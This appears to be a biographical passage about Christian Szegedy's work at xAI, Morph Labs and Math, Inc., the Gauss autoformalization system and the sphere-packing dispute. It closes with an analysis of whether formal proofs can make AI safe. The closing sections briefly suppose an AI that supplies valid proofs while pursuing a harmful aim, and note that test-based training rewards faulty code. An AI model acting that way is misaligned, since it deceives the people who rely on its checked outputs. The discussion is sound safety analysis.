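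Tests are a weaker check than proofs, though. Suppose a program meant to find the largest number in a list starts with 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a bigger number. It gives the right answer for (3, 7, 2) and (5, 1), but for (−4, −2) it returns 0, which is not in the list. An attempt to prove the program correct would fail on lists with only negative numbers, while tests would catch the mistake only if someone included such a list.

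Adding more tests helps less than one might expect. A program that fails on a fraction q of all inputs passes k random tests with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. If it fails on 1% of inputs, it passes 20 tests about 82% of the time and 100 tests about 37% of the time. A model that learns from tests alone is therefore rewarded for a good deal of faulty code.

### His later recollections of working there

Szegedy has since talked about xAI on two podcasts, The Flip Side's *Chris Szegedy on Co-Founding xAI with Elon Musk* (2025) and the Information Bottleneck episode of May 2026. The published notes are in the hosts' words, so they show which subjects he covered but don't record what he said. xAI takes up about eight of the 86 minutes in the first episode and six of the 73 in the second.

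The Information Bottleneck's hosts write of xAI's "first 12-person year". This probably means the year that began with twelve people, since Musk closed the launch talk by saying he looked forward to many more joining. The team had planned to stay fairly small. At the launch, one member said that computing power per person had been an important predictor of success in all his previous projects. He wanted a small group of experts with a lot of autonomy and hardware.

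The same hosts summarize Szegedy as saying that xAI hired people with proven track records "when 200K GPUs are at stake". GPUs are the chips that train AI models, and xAI's data center in Memphis reached 200,000 of them only around the time he left, so the figure applies to the end of his stay rather than the first year. Hiring this way makes sense because one engineer's bad decision can waste weeks of work on all of those chips.

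The notes also mention Musk's "dependency graph", an engineering term for a chart of which tasks have to wait for which others. Suppose a new data center needs four months to get electricity and three to get its chips, and training a model takes another three once both are in place. The model will be ready after seven months at the earliest. Getting the chips sooner wouldn't change that, but getting the electricity a month sooner would save a month. A manager who thinks this way will concentrate on whichever task is holding up the rest.

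On *The Flip Side*, Szegedy and the host, Andy Mai, discussed why meetings with Musk were so long and how deep Musk's technical knowledge goes. The long meetings are at least consistent with Musk wanting to follow the technical work himself.

Szegedy also recalled the need to balance the long-term vision with demonstrations for investors. At the launch, Musk had argued that xAI would be freer than Google or Microsoft because it was not publicly traded and so not subject to the market's incentives. But xAI still had to raise money to buy chips by the hundred thousand, and its investors wanted to see results too.

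## His departure in 2025 and his work at Morph Labs and Math, Inc.

Szegedy was the second member of the founding team to leave xAI. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) and Nolan's *X-odus* (2026) both date his exit to February 2025. Neither quotes a farewell post from him or a statement by xAI, so the date rests on press reports. He had certainly left by June 2025, when Morph Labs introduced him as a former co-founder of xAI.

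### Why he left

Szegedy has discussed his departure on at least two podcasts, and the notes to both connect it with formal mathematics. A December 2025 episode of The Flip Side has a 35-second chapter on the departure that also introduces "verified superintelligence", the goal of his later work. In May 2026 the hosts of The Information Bottleneck wrote that he left "to work on formal mathematics". The notes to an earlier TWIML AI interview, *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (September 2025), cover his new work but don't mention xAI.

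His explanation fits his career. He had been trying to build an AI mathematician since 2016, and at xAI he ended up working on code reasoning. But he offered this explanation at least ten months after leaving, while promoting a company that does formal mathematics. It also covers only what attracted him elsewhere, and something at xAI may also have made him want to leave.

Kyle Kosic left before Szegedy and returned to OpenAI in 2024, about a month before xAI announced a $6 billion funding round, according to Fortune (2024). Igor Babuschkin left after Szegedy, in August 2025, and Greg Yang followed in January 2026. Yuhuai Wu and Ba announced their exits within about a day of each other in February 2026. Toby Pohlen, Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang had left by mid-March, when Fortune (2026) counted nine of Musk's eleven co-founders as gone. Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen reportedly left later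 that month, which leaves only Musk from the original twelve. Wayt reported in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok had also left since SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026.

Reporters give various reasons for the other exits. Babuschkin started a venture capital firm, Yang had health problems, and Ba reportedly left amid tensions over demands for better models. According to The Decoder (2026), Wu's exit probably had nothing to do with the scandal over Grok's fake nude images, since he thanked Musk warmly. None of this is evidence about Szegedy, who left a year before SpaceX bought the company. In March 2026, Musk said that xAI's coding tools did not work and that the company needed rebuilding. Szegedy had worked on code at xAI, but he had left 13 months earlier.

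### From Morph Labs to Math, Inc.

In June 2025, Jesse Han announced that Szegedy was joining Morph Labs as chief scientist. Han, a former OpenAI researcher who had built an early neural theorem prover, made the announcement in *Infrastructure for the Singularity*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, a conference in San Francisco. He called Szegedy "perhaps the best person in the world for developing verified superintelligence".

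Morph's main product was Infinibranch, which copies a running virtual computer in a fraction of a second. An AI agent can use the copies to try several actions at once and keep the one that works. This helps only if there is a way to check which attempt worked. If an AI has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, 50 tries will include at least one correct answer about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), and a proof checker can pick it out. Without a checker, someone has to search through 50 answers that may all look plausible.

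Han also promised a model called Magi-1, due in the first quarter of 2026, that would branch in this way as it reasoned and verify the results. He said early versions already powered his demonstrations. It is unclear what became of Magi-1. Math, Inc.'s results have come from a different system, Gauss, and Magi-1 does not appear in the company's sphere-packing announcement or in the notes to Szegedy's three podcasts. Morph may have dropped it, or some of the work may have gone into Gauss.

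Math, Inc. spun out of Morph in the late summer of 2025. On 2 September, TWIML AI still introduced Szegedy only as Morph's chief scientist. On 11 September, Poiroux (2025) presented Math, Inc.'s first big result on the Lean community's forum, in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*. By December, The Flip Side described Szegedy as both chief scientist of Morph and "founder of Math Incorporated".

Szegedy was probably one of several founders of Math, Inc. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* credits Auguste Poiroux, a doctoral student in Lausanne, with helping to launch the company. Dahme's *Why We Invested in Math Inc* names Han as chief executive.

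The latest dated source for Szegedy's employment, from May 2026, still lists him at Math, Inc., without a title. Two other sources hint that he has left. AletheAI's undated page lists him as chief executive. Dahme, whose firm invested in Math, Inc., wrote some time after February 2026 that its team "literally created this field", but named only Han and the number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman. An investor making that claim would have had good reason to mention Szegedy.

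### How verified superintelligence would work

Han traced the problem of alignment, getting an AI to do what people want, to the vagueness of human language. He wanted AI systems to give their answers in a language that a computer can check. The process would work like this:

1. Somebody writes a specification, an exact statement of what the answer must satisfy.
2. The AI produces an answer and a formal proof that it meets the specification.
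3. A small trusted program, such as Lean's kernel, checks every step. Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, where the MIT physicist Max Tegmark presents a similar plan, puts its length at just 300 lines of Python.
4. If the check fails, the AI tries again. If it succeeds, people can use the answer without reading the proof.
5. The accepted proofs become training data for the next version of the AI.

If a program must find the largest number r in a list L, its specification requires that r is in L and that x ≤ r for every x in L. A proof that the program meets this specification covers every non-empty list.

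The last step could turn a careful AI into a superhuman one. Unlike ordinary training text, accepted proofs contain no invalid steps, and an AI can produce as many as its computing power allows. According to TWIML AI, Szegedy expects such data to help train models that surpass human scientists in specialized fields.

Valid proofs can be useless to learn from, though. Gauss has filled some of its code with proofs of facts like 4 = 2 + 2. The system still needs a way to choose theorems worth proving, the same problem that led Szegedy to rely on the existing literature in 2019.

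Most of that literature has still not been formalized in Lean. In spring 2026 Nature quoted the researcher Luong as saying there was "only a handful of problems you can formalize". The Information Bottleneck discussed with Szegedy how to make Mathlib, Lean's library, 100 to 1,000 times larger. Mathlib had about 2 million lines in early 2026, so it would grow to between 200 million and 2 billion.

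### What Gauss has proved

Gauss is an AI agent that translates mathematics into Lean and fills in missing proofs. Math, Inc. has reported three main results:

| Result | Announced | Lean code | Time | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem | September 2025 | About 25,000 lines | Three weeks | Some scaffolding, and review of key steps |
| Sphere packing in 8 dimensions | February 2026 | Project grew from about 20,000 to 80,000 lines, later cut to 60,000 | Five days | Definitions, detailed plan and the existing code |
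| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | February 2026 | About 120,000 lines | Two weeks | The original paper, and earlier work on 8 dimensions |

The prime number theorem estimates the number of primes up to x. The strong version also bounds the error by a constant times x·e^(−c√(ln x)), for some positive number c. The Riemann hypothesis would imply a much tighter bound.

The Information Bottleneck's hosts wrote that Gauss did the work in two weeks and that experts had expected it to take another year. Math, Inc.'s *Introducing Gauss, an agent for autoformalization* (2025) gives three weeks, a more reliable figure because the company published it at the time. On its project page, the company says Gauss produced most of the statements and proofs, with "targeted human scaffolding".

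The sphere packing problem is to find the largest fraction of space that equal balls can fill without overlapping. In 2016, Maryna Viazovska proved that the best arrangement in 8 dimensions is E8, which fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes how people and Gauss shared the work of formalizing her proof. Sidharth Hariharan and Viazovska began the project in March 2024. Their team wrote the definitions, the statement of the theorem and a blueprint, which is a plan that breaks the argument into small steps.

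Viazovska's proof needs a function built from two parts, a and b. The Fourier transform, an operation that breaks a function into waves, must leave a unchanged and reverse the sign of b. The team had no formal proof of this until Gauss supplied one, because the argument follows paths that touch a line where some of the functions involved are undefined.

Dahme's claim that Gauss worked with "no humans in the loop" is therefore wrong for 8 dimensions. Poiroux told Scientific American that for 24 dimensions, "we only gave Gauss the paper, nothing else". But the 24-dimensional result builds on the 8-dimensional one, so Gauss probably also benefited from the human team's definitions.

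Line counts are a poor measure of achievement. According to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing*, the code reached 500,000 lines before Gauss shortened it to about 200,000. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude has since formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, using about 14 million lines.

It is hard to say how much of Gauss is Szegedy's work. The sphere-packing paper lists seven authors, including Poiroux but not Szegedy. It was also Poiroux who responded on the company's behalf when the human team complained.

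### The dispute over sphere packing

*Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) gives the human team's side. Jeremy Avigad directs an American institute for computer-aided mathematics and works at Carnegie Mellon University, where Hariharan is a doctoral student. Math, Inc. had contributed openly to the project in November 2025 and then "went dark". A few weeks before Avigad wrote his essay, Hariharan came to his office looking pale because he had just learned that the company had finished the proof. Avigad uses a colleague's term for what the company did, "drive-by proving".

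The team worried about credit, since most of its members were early in their careers and had done almost two years of work. They also worried that the company would call the project finished. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, so Avigad thought the formal proof on its own was "close to worthless". The team wanted to understand the argument better and write code that others could build on. Hariharan told Scientific American that the team had also set aside part of the work for a student's thesis.

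Poiroux replied that Math, Inc. was too small to improve its system and work on the project at once, so it concentrated on the system. It then tried the 8-dimensional proof as a test, and the complete result came as a surprise. "In the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences," he said, and he promised to be more careful in future. The company's announcement says that after its first contributions it "set [its] sights" on completing the rest of the project, which sounds more deliberate than a test. The two accounts can both be true, but neither explains why nobody told the team.

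The two sides have since cooperated and are now cleaning up the code together. Hariharan (2026) opened a public discussion of the result on 23 February in *Discussion for Autoformalization*, and the company's announcement credited the team by name. Hariharan and colleagues found that Gauss repeated itself, wrote some proofs hundreds of lines long, and proved special cases of results that Mathlib already contained. They concluded that generating the proof had been easier than shortening it, and they were still investigating how closely it follows the intended argument.

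### Does a proof make an AI safe?

A proof guarantees only that an answer meets its specification. Suppose the largest-number specification mistakenly omits the condition that r must be in the list. The faulty program that starts at 0 would then pass, even though it returns 0 for a list of negative numbers, because no number in such a list is larger than 0. An AI could prove that the program meets the remaining condition for every possible list, and the checker would rightly accept the proof.

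Mathematicians can catch such mistakes by comparing the formal statement with the one in a textbook, but most everyday concepts have no textbook definition to check against. Szegedy discussed this problem on The Flip Side, in a four-minute segment on "the limits of formalizing concepts like 'cat detection'", but the notes don't include what he concluded.

His work on adversarial examples illustrates the limits of specification in image recognition. A specification can require a network to give the same label to a photograph x and to every x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε. Proving that a network meets this requirement would rule out that kind of attack on that photograph. But a network that labels every image "truck" would also meet it. To exclude such a network, the specification would have to identify which photographs show cats, and the only practical way to do that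 is to have people label examples, as they already do for ordinary training.

"Harm" is harder still, because people disagree about it and it depends on what happens in the world after the AI acts. A specification can forbid particular actions, such as sending data to another computer, but the list will have gaps. The same difficulty affects the chemistry and biology that Szegedy hopes to cover. A proof about a protein starts from a model of it, and only an experiment can show that the protein behaves like the model.

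Tegmark avoids part of the problem by having neural networks write verified programs, then using the programs instead of the networks. In his tests this worked for 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but only 27% in Lean. He conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, people will be able to extract a larger share of the networks' knowledge into checkable code. The safety case depends heavily on this conjecture, because people will be tempted to use the networks directly if the most capable ones have abilities that nobody can extract.

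The checker can also fail. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept a false theorem, and advises extra tests for any AI-written proof. This is a smaller worry than problems with the specification, since several independent programs can check the same proof.

TWIML AI's notes describe Szegedy's approach as "a robust path toward AI safety". In his undated abstract *AI for automating mathematics*, Szegedy more cautiously calls automated formalization "a promising direction" for both mathematics and the safety of AI systems. The Information Bottleneck's hosts ended by asking him whether people can formally verify alignment. They discussed the question for about two minutes, but their summary does not include his answer.

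Verifying alignment would require an exact statement of what people want and a proof about a network with billions of learned numbers. Gauss does not do this, since the checker examines its proofs and not its goals. An AI could give a valid proof whenever asked and still pursue a harmful aim in everything else it did. Avigad makes a more modest case for formal methods, arguing that they let people demand justifications they can check independently, and so keep decisions in human hands.

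The Information Bottleneck's hosts also report that Szegedy "distrusts humanity more than he distrusts AI". If he is right that people are the greater danger, formal proof is only a partial remedy. Verified software would make some attacks harder by removing flaws that attackers exploit. But people also write the specifications, and a proof checker will accept a valid proof that a program meets its specification whether the program guides a missile or runs a pacemaker.
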